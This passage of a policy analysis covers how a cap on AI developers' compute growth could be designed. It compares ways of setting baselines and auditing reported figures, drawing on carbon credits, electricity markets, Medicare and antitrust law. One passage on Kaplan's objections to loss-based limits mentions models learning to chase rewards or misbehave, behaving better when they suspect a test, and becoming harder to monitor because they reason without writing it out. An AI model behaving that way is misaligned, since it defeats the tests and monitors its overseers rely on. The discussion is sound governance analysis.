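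There seems to be no public evidence that developers timed releases to benefit from the clause. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days too late to qualify, which suggests that it didn't much value the later compliance date. One release can't show how other companies behaved, but a widespread rush would probably have included that summer's most anticipated model.

A release date is easy to observe, but using it as the cutoff leaves the problem of later modifications. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and the developer's later work on it counts as part of the same model. That makes sense for paperwork, which a company would otherwise have to redo after every update. Under a compute cap, the same rule could let a developer add years of training to an exempt model.

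### Tests for a started run

A regulator that exempts existing runs needs a test that it can check from contracts, payments or computer logs. Developers could satisfy each of the obvious ones with a token start:

| Evidence that a run has begun | How a developer could satisfy it cheaply |
|---|---|
| A signed contract for computing power | Sign several contracts that it can cancel or use for other work |
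| A checkpoint from the first training steps | Train for an hour on a few chips and store the result, as yards stored keels |
| 5% of the budget spent | Buy chips or data it needs anyway and assign them to the run |
| 5% of the planned compute used | Start many runs at once, or declare a small run and extend it later |
| Continuous training since the start date | Keep the run going slowly on a few chips |

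Even the compute-based test is weak by itself. For a run of 120 units, 5% is six units. A developer could start ten such runs with 60 units, the same amount that went into the half-finished run, and would still have 1,140 exempt units to use. It might have had no serious plan to finish some of these runs.

A better rule would exempt further compute only up to the amount the developer had already put into the run. The half-finished run would then get all of its remaining 60 units, while a run that had used six units would get only six more. Splitting 60 units among ten runs would not help the developer, who would still have only 60 exempt units in total.

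This rule has a flaw too, because each unit of compute a developer uses before the deadline exempts another unit afterwards. The regulator should therefore count only compute used before a control date that has already passed. It should also require the developer to finish by a fixed date, as the Norwegian Sea rule does for ships, and end the exemption when the run reaches its declared size.

Counting the remaining compute against the allowance avoids most of these disputes, because the regulator doesn't need to know when a run began. But this rule is harder on small developers. In the example, the run has 60 units left. A developer allowed 30 units in the first year and 45 in the second would need all of the first year's allowance and two-thirds of the second's to finish it. The regulator could let such a developer finish now and deduct the excess from its later allowances, which would not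 increase its total compute.

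## Checking the starting figures that developers report

A control date can stop developers from running extra compute to raise their baselines, but they could still misreport what they ran before it, and the regulator would depend on them for most of the evidence. Carbon and electricity markets have faced the same problem, because both have paid companies for beating baselines they could influence.

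### Credits for destroying a waste gas

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions. Each credit stood for one tonne of CO2 equivalent, and buyers in rich countries used the credits to meet their targets. Some of the largest sellers were factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22. The manufacturing process always produces some HFC-23, a waste gas that these factories had previously released into the air.

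A factory's credits for a year were roughly:

credits = tonnes of HCFC-22 made × waste ratio × 11,700

The waste ratio is the amount of HFC-23 produced per tonne of HCFC-22, and one tonne of HFC-23 causes as much warming as 11,700 tonnes of CO2. Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, calculated that at €10 a credit, a factory with a waste ratio of 3% earned €3.51 in credits for each kilogram of HCFC-22 it made and spent €0.09 destroying the waste. The credits were worth about twice as much as the HCFC-22, which sold as a refrigerant for about €1.60 per kilogram.

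More waste therefore meant more credits. A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year with a waste ratio of 1.3% would earn about 1.5 million credits. If it ran its process less efficiently, with a ratio of 3%, it would earn 3.5 million credits, which would bring in an extra €20 million a year.

The CDM's Executive Board saw this danger and set limits that made factories' historical figures valuable. Only existing factories could take part, and they had to supply at least three years of production data from 2000 to 2004. Added capacity earned nothing, and the Board accepted waste ratios of up to 3%.

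The chemical company DuPont wanted a much stricter ratio. Its American plant had reached 1.3%, and it argued that the Board should credit only the world's best practice. The CDM producers replied that their factories could not match the efficiency of plants in rich countries. The Board settled on 3% when it had data from only two factories.

The 19 participating factories later reported an average ratio of 2.99%. Its closeness to 3% is suspicious, but honest reports could also have produced it, because the Board had chosen 3% as a rough average for developing countries. The first ten factories' ratios also varied by about 0.6 percentage points around the average, which suggests that they weren't all aiming for exactly 3%. The growth in output gives slightly more reason for suspicion. Analysts had expected HCFC-22 production in developing countries to grow by 33% from 2002 to 2004, but at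 the participating factories it grew by 50%. Some of them could easily have made more HCFC-22 because they could switch between gases. Wara concedes that the public data can't show whether the factories were responding to customers or to the credits.

Evidence from after the payments began is stronger. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2010) reported that several factories' HCFC-22 output matched the amount eligible for credits every year. Before the payments, it had been lower or more variable. Ordinary demand would be unlikely to stop at the credit limit. Schneider (2011) analysed the projects in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* and proposed replacing each factory's own history with an ambitious common benchmark. In a comment on that paper with the same title, Calel (2011) was persuaded by its evidence that the safeguards had failed. The World Bank, which had invested in the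 credits, defended the method.

In 2015, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported a similar pattern in Russia under a separate Kyoto scheme. Factories there produced more waste gas than ever before once doing so could earn them more credits. In *Carbon credits scheme linked to increased production of greenhouse gases*, a news report on the study, Schneider calls this "a loophole in the rules of the Kyoto Protocol".

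The Board cut the maximum waste ratio to 1% in 2011, and the European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013. Even the original limits had kept companies from building new factories to earn the credits, and a factory with a ratio above 3% earned no credits for destroying the excess.

China's government had little reason to want lower baselines, because it taxed the revenue from these credits at 65%. Under an international AI growth cap, a government whose national allowance depended on its developers' reports would also gain from high figures, so it should not be the only one checking those reports.

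### Paper mills that switched off their generators

Gaming was hard to distinguish from ordinary production in the HFC-23 case. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale electricity markets, had clearer evidence in a dispute over two paper mills in Maine.

In 2007, New England's grid operator was paying large customers to use less electricity from the grid. It measured each reduction against a baseline taken from the customer's earlier purchases. The Rumford and Lincoln mills had generators that normally supplied much of their power. FERC found that the mills cut back this generation and bought more from the grid while the operator was setting their baselines, then resumed normal generation.

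Suppose a mill needs 50 megawatts and normally generates 40 itself. If it turns the generator off during the baseline days, its baseline is 50. When it turns the generator back on, it buys 10 megawatts and gets paid for a reduction of 40, although it is operating as usual.

The programme also excluded from the baseline any day when the operator accepted a customer's offer to cut its use. A mill could therefore make cheap offers every day to keep an inflated baseline from being updated.

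Richard Silkman ran Competitive Energy Services, a consultancy that advised Rumford and enrolled it in the programme. His side argued that the programme's rules did not forbid what the mill had done. FERC answered that a scheme could be fraudulent without breaking a specific programme rule. These are the amounts it sought or agreed in 2013:

| Party | Payments to return | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rumford, which settled | $2.8 million | $10 million |
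| Lincoln | $379,000 | $5 million |
| Competitive Energy Services | $167,000 | $7.5 million |
| Silkman | | $1.25 million |

Silkman and his company contested the penalties in federal court for years. A compute rule could avoid much of that argument by requiring the baseline to reflect normal operations and defining "normal".

The mills' meters were accurate, so an audit of the readings alone would have found nothing wrong. The auditor also needed to know how the generators usually ran. Similarly, a compute auditor should compare the baseline window with the months before and after it, and ask about jobs that appear only during the window.

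Penalties also have to be larger than the gain, because some false reports will escape detection. In the earlier example, each extra unit in the baseline was worth about $600,000 in expected allowances, so falsely reporting 30 units would be worth $18 million. If auditors catch one false report in three and remove the extra units, the fine must exceed $36 million, or twice the gain, to make cheating unprofitable on average. Rumford's penalty was about 3.5 times its gain, which would be enough at those odds.

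### Choices that change a compute figure

A developer may not need to lie to report a high baseline. It can often choose the most favourable of several reasonable methods.

Counting chips is the simplest example. Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can theoretically perform per second. By this measure, one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips counts as 2.53 H100s. But it draws only about 1.44 times as much power, so a baseline calculated from electricity use would give it a much lower weight. A developer with many new chips would argue for the measure based on operations per second.

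Estimates of a whole fleet can differ too. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 at 384,000 H100 equivalents using the company's power figures, but at 506,000 using its spending on cloud computing. If the cap allowed growth of 50% a year, starting from the higher figure would let OpenAI reach a given level of compute about eight months sooner. The two methods agree to within about 6% for the end of 2025, so the advantage would be smaller if the baseline were set then.

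Developers have even more choice in how they measure their largest training run. *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts two methods. A developer can calculate the operations from the model's design, or multiply the chips' peak speed by the number of chip-days used. Chips in large pretraining runs usually reach only about 30% to 50% of their peak speed. Unless the developer corrects for this, the second method would give a figure about two to three times as high as the first for the same run.

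The guidance was written for laws that apply extra safety duties above a compute threshold, under which a high estimate only adds to a developer's duties. Under a growth cap, a high baseline estimate would give the developer larger allowances, so the regulator should require the same method for the baseline and later years.

Another of the Forum's principles could help a developer inflate a baseline. When a company merges separately trained models and trains the result further, the compute used for all of them counts towards the new model. This is a sensible way to measure what went into a model, but a developer could merge a few old models during the baseline window, train the result briefly, and report one very large run. The developer could also count compute from discarded versions of a model, which the Forum normally excludes, by merging them into the final one.

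The research total also depends on whether the log counts idle time. A research team might reserve 1,000 chips for a month and use them half the time. A log of reservations would then show twice as much research use as a log of activity.

Two companies could both claim the same rented chips. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this could take up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Anthropic pays for the compute when cloud companies sell access to its models, while OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to run its models. If a regulator followed the companies' accounts, compute used in similar ways would count towards Anthropic's total but not OpenAI's. A new contract could also change a developer's total even if no chips moved. The regulator should assign each chip-hour to one company, probably the one that decides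 what the chip does.

Research categories are even harder to check. Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly, but say the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't hide work with large capabilities benefits in another category. A broad definition makes sense for a limit on capabilities compute because it makes evasion harder, but it also lets developers count more work toward their baseline.

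In an illustrative company, capabilities research takes 64% of compute. If the company also counted its idle chips and other research as capabilities research, the figure would rise to 75%. That would raise its baseline by 17% and, under a 50% cap on annual growth, put it almost five months ahead of where the accurate baseline would.

A company gains from defining capabilities research broadly in the baseline only if it uses a narrower definition later. If it counts the same kind of experiment as capabilities research in both periods, the baseline rises, but so does the later use that counts toward the cap. The auditor should therefore classify a mixed sample of jobs from both periods, without knowing which period each job came from.

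### When developers would report too little

Developers have a reason to exaggerate only when a higher figure brings them more permission. The direction depends on the rule:

| Type of rule | Most profitable misreport before the start | Most profitable misreport afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Growth cap with a fixed baseline from the developer's own past | Too much capabilities compute | Too little capabilities compute |
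| Cap on the share used for capabilities | None | Too much total compute, too little capabilities compute |
| Absolute ceiling set independently of past use | None | Too little of whatever the ceiling measures |

Under a 15% share cap, a developer with a total of 100 units of compute may use 15 for capabilities. If it persuades the auditor to count another 25 units that a cloud partner uses to run the developer's models, it may use 18.75, a quarter more, without giving up anything.

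Chip conversion could have a similar effect. For example, a company might serve customers on 100 H100s and do research on 100 GB200s. Research would then take 72% of its compute by Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, but 59% by power. A company that kept its best chips for research would want the regulator to count power.

With an absolute ceiling of 400 units, by contrast, a developer that used 450 would want to report 400 or less, by leaving out failed experiments and assigning chips to partners. Auditors would therefore look for missing work. Auditors checking the baseline for a growth cap would look for reported work that never happened or belongs in another category, but once the cap began, they would have to look for missing work too.

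### What verified disclosures could establish

Larsen and Dean call their audit system Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. A company would record every job on its chips in a database, including the user, the chip type, the GPU-hours, and the model and data involved. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. The company would adjust the hours for chip quality, estimate its idle compute and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify.

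These records could expose several kinds of false starting claims. An auditor could check whether a developer reported more GPU-hours than its chips could supply. If the developer described work done for customers as research, the auditor could check whether the output was ever used in training. The auditor could also look for the model that a supposed experiment produced, or rerun a small part of the job to check the logged running time.

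The system would be much less useful against developers who run pointless jobs to raise their starting figures, because the logs of those jobs would still be accurate. Reviewers might notice that nobody used the results, but many honest experiments also fail and produce results that nobody uses.

A new logging system also could not directly cover a baseline window that had already closed. Companies would have to reconstruct earlier use from whatever records they had kept, and might no longer know what each job was for. Using a window that has already closed best prevents a rush, but may therefore mean relying on the worst data. A regulator could reduce this problem by ordering developers to preserve their existing logs well before it decides whether to introduce a cap.

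Outside auditors would also need access that developers may not want to give. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes a voluntary review it conducted in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw confidential evidence and published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions would withhold information that could speed up its competitors.

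That concern is legitimate, and METR had the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material. But baselines determine how much growth each developer is allowed, so rivals will want to know whether each other's figures are right. The regulator could publish the final baseline, the method and the size of any correction, while keeping the job records secret. Rivals would still have to trust the auditor, which should not depend on the developer for its next contract.

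### Kaplan's objections to pretraining loss

A loss figure might seem easier to audit than thousands of jobs, because an evaluator can run the model on a fixed set of text. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but he has three objections to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay, gives these figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests:

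| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A developer's baseline loss would therefore be a poor measure of how capable its models were when the cap began.

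His second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model. They could, for example, change how they reduce the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train the model to do something other than predict the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by reporting a worse figure. To get a worse score on a capability index, however, they would have to sell a worse product or lie.

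Under a growth cap on loss, a developer would want to report low loss in the baseline window and high loss later. If the cap lets loss fall by 0.01 a year, a change in training that adds 0.01 to every later figure would hide a year of progress. On Anthropic's scale, that amount is slightly less than the difference between Fable 5.2 and the November model.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of the same weakness. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, and could read the training code and data to look for subtler ones. They could also give the model a little extra training to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. But Larsen and colleagues admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company could have good reasons to change its training objective.

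Kaplan's third objection is about safety. If a rule limited only pretraining, developers might start from smaller models and use much more reinforcement learning. Mistakes in the rewards could then teach models to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan compares four recent Claude models that went through later training together. In automated tests, misbehaviour scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

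Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better only because it suspected it was being tested. Models with lower loss are also harder to monitor because, as OpenAI found, they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

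Loss figures also can't be compared between companies. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, while OpenAI's unreleased model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. A direct comparison would make Anthropic's first model look far better than OpenAI's newest. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

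Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. It would have to be secret, or developers could train on it to get a low baseline. Measuring each company only against its own past would not fully solve the problem, because its figures may not be comparable if it changes its units during the baseline window. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens introduced with GPT-4o.

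Kaplan would track loss alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would verify the results. Using several measures would make gaming harder, but the capability scores aren't fully comparable yet, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. This difference doesn't affect comparisons among OpenAI's models, which are enough to support the first objection.

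### Using records from before anyone expected a cap

The best evidence against an inflated baseline is a record that the developer made when it had no baseline to inflate. For AI, this mostly means records from before Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026. A regulator could ask for:

- cloud invoices and electricity bills, which show how much capacity the developer paid for
- delivery and installation records for chips
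- original job logs and saved checkpoints, with their dates
- internal budgets and reports that divide compute between research and customers

No single piece of evidence is enough to verify a developer's starting figure. An invoice shows that a developer rented chips, but not what it did with them. A budget shows what managers planned, which may differ from what researchers ran. Together, these sources limit how much a developer can exaggerate, because a false research total would have to be consistent with the bills, the chips and the surviving models.

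Older records can have other biases. A company raising money may exaggerate its computing power to investors, while a company close to a legal compute threshold may prefer a low estimate. The regulator can compare documents with opposite biases. If the investor presentation and the threshold calculation give similar figures, both are probably about right.

Public statements can also help check reported figures. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer. 机器之心 notes that California's and New York's AI laws use that number as a threshold. McCandlish made the statement after the pacing debate began, but it would still make it harder for Anthropic to claim later that its typical training run in 2026 was much larger.

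Records will sometimes disagree even when developers report honestly. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests several innocent explanations, such as Anthropic expanding late in the year or using cheaper chips. OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity could also be wrong. A regulator should ask the developer to explain a mismatch like this before deciding whether to penalize it.

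If the records still leave a range of possible figures, the regulator should use the low end for the baseline and let the developer prove a higher figure. A developer would then gain nothing from the uncertainty that poor logs create, and would lose little if its logs were good. Small companies may have worse records for innocent reasons, so the regulator could accept invoices alone from any developer below a certain size.

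## Choosing between each developer's history and an industry-wide baseline

Auditors would have less to catch if a developer's figures had less effect on its own allowance. Most of the examples so far have used a firm-specific baseline, which comes from one developer's past. An industry-wide baseline combines all developers' figures, and a common formula then sets each developer's allowance.

A regulator has four main options:

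- Under an own-history rule, each developer's allowance grows from what that developer used before.
- Under an equal-share rule, the regulator adds up what the whole industry used, applies the permitted growth and divides the result equally.
- Under a leader-based rule, every developer may use as much as the largest one did, plus the permitted growth.
- In an auction, the regulator sells the industry's total allowance to the highest bidders.

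Developers A, B and C from the earlier example use 100, 60 and 20 units a year. With permitted growth of 50%, their first-year allowances would be:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total | Extra allowance if A inflates its baseline by 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 150 | 90 | 30 | 270 | 30 for A |
| Equal shares | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 | 10 each |
| Leader-based limit | 150 | 150 | 150 | 450 | 30 each |
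| Auction | Depends on bids | Depends on bids | Depends on bids | 270 | None, though 30 more units go on sale |

With equal shares, A would have to cut its present use by 10%, while C could grow 4.5 times. A would gain only a third as much from inflating its use as under the own-history rule, because its extra units would be averaged across three developers. In the earlier dollar example, an extra unit in the window was worth about $600,000 in later allowances, and the developer stopped after 30 units. With equal shares, it would be worth $200,000, and the developer would stop after ten. A would also gain no advantage over its rivals, because their allowances would rise by as much as its own.

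The leader-based rule gives A as many extra units as the own-history rule does, but A can't use them to pull ahead. B and C have no reason to inflate unless they can overtake A. The drawback is that the rule allows a loose total of 2.5 times what the three use now. C couldn't fill its allowance in a year, but if all three tried to grow fourfold, they would use 380 units, compared with 270 under the own-history rule.

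An auction doesn't reward past use. If permission to use one unit is worth $400,000, selling 270 units could raise up to $108 million a year. Free allocation would leave that money with the developers. But A might outbid C for nearly everything, and three bidders could keep the price down by agreeing not to compete.

### Yardstick competition

Economists call the idea behind industry-wide baselines yardstick competition. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) deals with regulated monopolies, which have little reason to cut costs. If a regulator sets each company's price equal to that company's cost, a company that saves a dollar has to lower its price by a dollar. Shleifer proposed basing each company's price on the costs of identical companies elsewhere. A company that saves a dollar then keeps it, because its cost doesn't affect its price. In the model, every company cuts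 costs by the amount that is best for society.

An AI regulator could copy this exactly by basing each developer's limit on the average use of its rivals. No developer could then raise its own limit by inflating its own use. But A, B and C are far from identical, so the largest developer would get the smallest limit. A's limit would be 1.5 times the average of 60 and 20, or 60 units, while B would get 90 and C would get 120. A would also have a reason to hide some of its compute, because each unit it left out would lower B's and C's limits by 0.75 units each.

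Shleifer extends the mechanism to companies that differ in ways the regulator can observe. An AI regulator would need to adjust for whatever justifies A's larger size without using A's past compute, and it isn't obvious what that would be. The equal-share rule is a weaker form of yardstick competition, since a developer's own figure still counts for a third of the average in this example.

### Europe's carbon benchmarks

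Regulators of emissions markets face a similar choice when they give away some of their allowances, as most do. They usually base the amounts on past emissions or efficiency benchmarks, according to ICAP, a forum for governments that run such markets. The EU has tried both methods.

From 2005 to 2012, each EU government drew up its own plan for free allowances, based mostly on plants' past emissions. I4CE's *Free allocations under Phase 3 benchmarks* (2013) reports that this led to over-generous allocations, inconsistencies between countries and distorted incentives to cut emissions.

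Since 2013, manufacturers have received free allowances according to product benchmarks. A benchmark is the average amount of greenhouse gas that the most efficient 10% of plants emit per tonne of product. The European Commission set the benchmarks in 2011, starting from figures for 2007 and 2008, so the measurement period had already ended. A plant's free allocation is roughly the benchmark multiplied by its own past output, though later changes in output can alter it.

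Suppose two plants each make a million tonnes of a product. One emits 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product, which is also the benchmark, and the other emits 0.9. An allocation based on past emissions would give them 700,000 and 900,000 allowances. The benchmark would give each plant 700,000, so the dirtier one would have to buy 200,000 more or cut its emissions.

Most plants lost some of their free allowances this way, since only the most efficient tenth receive their full allocation free, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. Power stations lost more, since they now usually have to buy their allowances (European Commission, *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*).

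Benchmarks make distortion much harder when there are many plants. If 100 plants make a product, ten of them set the benchmark. One of those ten would have to emit 10% more to raise the benchmark by 1%, and the other 90 can't raise it by polluting more. But the formula still rewards a plant for having been large, because it also counts the plant's own output.

Companies have also argued over which products should share a benchmark. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, complains that the EU's treatment of grey clinker (used in cement) and hot metal (used in steel) favours incumbents and outdated processes. It wants "one product, one benchmark". According to Table.Media's *ETS benchmarks* (2026), free allowances would still have covered 75% of emissions under the benchmarks the Commission proposed in May 2026, and nobody seemed entirely satisfied with the proposal.

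The method doesn't transfer easily to AI, which has no standard unit of output like a tonne of cement. A regulator could try to measure compute per point on a capability index and give each developer the compute that the most efficient developer would need. But a developer planning a more capable model would then receive more compute, which defeats the purpose of the cap.

### Medicare's regional benchmarks

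Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, rewards groups of doctors and hospitals called accountable care organizations (ACOs) for keeping costs down. An ACO receives part of the savings if its patients cost less than a benchmark. ACOs therefore want a high benchmark, just as developers would want a high baseline.

Medicare originally based the benchmark on an ACO's own past spending. Liu and colleagues (2016) found that this favoured groups that had been expensive before they joined. It also meant that an ACO that saved money got a lower benchmark in its next contract. In 2016, Medicare's managers began to mix in regional spending when ACOs renewed, to make the target "more independent of its historical expenditures", as the final rule in the Federal Register (2016) puts it. The formula was roughly:

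new benchmark = own past spending + weight × (regional spending − own past spending)

The weight on regional spending started at 35%, or 25% for ACOs that spent more than their region, according to CMS (2016), the agency that runs Medicare. An ACO that had spent $10,000 a patient in a $12,000 region would get a benchmark of $10,700, while one that had spent $12,000 in a $10,000 region would get $11,500. The second ACO's benchmark was $500 a patient lower than under the old method, and would have been $700 lower with a 35% weight. CMS introduced the lower weight after public comments.

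The change weakened the penalty for saving without removing it. If an ACO cuts its spending by $100 a patient in every base year, its next benchmark falls by $65 instead of $100. If it also treats 40% of the patients who make up the regional average, that average falls by $40, and the benchmark falls by $79 in all. Wakely's *Medicare Shared Savings Program Proposed Updates* (2022), a consultancy paper, lists this effect on the regional average among the problems CMS was still trying to fix six years later. AI developers would have the same problem because there are so few of them. In the example, A alone accounts for 56% of the compute.

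ACOs do seem to respond to which years affect their next benchmark. Cappello, an economist, finds that their average savings rate is 40% higher in years that don't. Other differences between the two kinds of years might explain some of this large gap.

Regional benchmarks also created a new cost for Medicare, because groups that already spent less than their region could join and collect payments without saving anything more. Cappello finds evidence that such groups were more likely to take part. A voluntary AI cap with equal shares would have a similar problem, because C would join and A would stay out.

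NAACOS (2024), the ACOs' trade association, complains that ACOs' benchmarks still fall with each new agreement, even though they have saved Medicare over $21 billion before bonuses. Medicare's new LEAD programme bases the starting benchmark on an ACO's own history and keeps the same base years for ten years, according to Wakely. That stops savings from lowering later benchmarks. But the base years for groups starting in 2027 are 2024 to 2026, and 2026 isn't over yet, so this year's figures will affect their benchmarks for a decade.

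### Europe's HFC quotas

The EU combined both approaches when it began to limit HFCs, the refrigerant gases that the Kigali Amendment covers. From 2015, companies needed a quota to import or produce HFCs in bulk. The European Commission's *Assessing the quota allocation method in accordance with Regulation (EU) No 517/2014* (2017) reports that 78 established companies received 89% of the quota, based on their activity from 2009 to 2012, and that the other 11% went into a reserve for newcomers, who only had to declare how much they needed.

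The Commission had proposed the system in 2012, the last year of the window, so established companies had little chance to inflate their baselines, but they could still stockpile. The International Institute of Refrigeration reported that bulk imports of HFCs were about 90% higher in 2014 than in 2013. IEMA's *Firms stockpiled fluorinated gases* attributes most of the increase to companies preparing for the quotas. This was a pre-enactment rush rather than baseline inflation, because the extra imports earned no quota for 2015 to 2017.

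The stockpile probably delayed the limit's effect. In 2015, companies used 8% less than the EU allowed, partly because many still had gas from the year before. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) shows that supply didn't fall sharply until 2018, when it was 27% below its 2017 level.

The newcomers' reserve caused a different problem, because companies could get more quota by registering subsidiaries. Newcomers together asked for several times as much HFC as the whole EU market was allowed, so nearly all of them received the same small share. A company that registered nine subsidiaries alongside itself in 2017 would have received almost ten times as much quota as it would have alone. The number of newcomers rose by 73% in two years, from about 335 to 579, and some seemed to have links to each other or to established companies.

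*Strengthening the F-Gas Regulation* (2020), by the environmental group ECOS, says newcomers could get free quota with a simple declaration and then sell it for a profit. To prevent this, the EU's regulation banned them from transferring quota. They could still let equipment importers use it, but only if they also supplied the gas.

Honest newcomers were among those who lost out. If the reserve stayed the same size, each company's share of it fell by about 42% between 2015 and 2017. The EU lacked data on equipment importers' past use, so it gave them no free quota, and some complained about the price of using other companies' quota. ECOS estimates that free allocation also cost the EU over €8 billion in six years, assuming it could have sold the quota for €10 a tonne of CO2 equivalent.

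From 2018, the EU recalculated quotas every three years using more recent figures, which turned newcomers into established companies with their own history. A subsidiary created to claim a share of the reserve could therefore gain a lasting baseline. The European Commission (2021) still listed the "multiplication of bulk importers" as a problem.

### An industry with few developers

An equal-share rule weakens the incentive to inflate because each developer receives only an equal share of any increase in allowances it causes. With 100 developers, one that ran an extra unit would recover only 1% of the resulting increase. With five it would recover a fifth, and with three a third. CNAS, a US think tank, predicted several years ago that the rising cost of training might leave only a few companies at the frontier, which is roughly what has happened.

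Developers can also inflate their baselines together more easily when there are few of them. If A alone raises its baseline by 20 units, it gains 10 units under equal shares. If all three raise theirs by 20, each gains 30, as much as under the own-history rule. Suppose each extra unit costs $300,000 more than the work is worth. A developer inflating alone would gain only $200,000 per extra unit and lose money overall, but if all three inflated together, each would gain $600,000 per extra unit and make a profit.

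Developers might not need a secret agreement to inflate an industry-wide baseline together. If they publish how much compute they use, each can see whether the others are expanding and respond. The best protection is again to base the baseline on a period that has already ended.

Under the leader-based rule, B and C would benefit from helping A inflate its baseline. For example, B could rent 20 units of capacity to A during the window. A's baseline would rise to 120, and all three would get a limit of 180 instead of 150. Rivals already commonly make such deals, as when Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre from xAI. A regulator would therefore find it hard to tell an attempt to raise the limit from ordinary business. It could base the limit on several large developers, or exclude capacity that they rent from one another.

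### Antitrust law

Developers could try to agree on a common baseline, but US antitrust law makes that risky. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. They say the agreement mostly took shape on September 12, when Amodei published his call for pacing and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

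The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

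AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request with that phrase, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One pointed to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this dispute suggests.

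A private agreement that capped each company based on its own history would probably look worst to a court, because it would preserve each company's share of the industry's compute. A common ceiling would at least let smaller companies catch up. If Congress imposed the cap, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal, so the choice of baseline should matter much less for antitrust.

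Even then, the regulator should collect the figures itself. Industry associations gathered the data for the EU's carbon benchmarks under the Commission's guidance, and third parties verified it, according to EUbusiness. If AI companies gathered their data through a trade body, they would have a regular reason to discuss how much compute each was using.

### Unlike developers and new companies

A common limit affects developers differently if they use compute in different ways. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that training one version of OpenAI's o1 model to reason took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and improved the model far more per operation than pretraining did. Two developers with the same allowance could therefore make very different progress. A company that mostly pretrains new models would ask for more compute than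 one that mostly improves existing ones.

The regulator could set separate limits for different kinds of developer, but each developer would then argue that it belonged in a category of its own. If it succeeded, its category's average would be its own history. Medicare can adjust benchmarks for patients' health, which doctors don't choose, but developers can change the obvious things to adjust for in AI, such as revenue or number of users.

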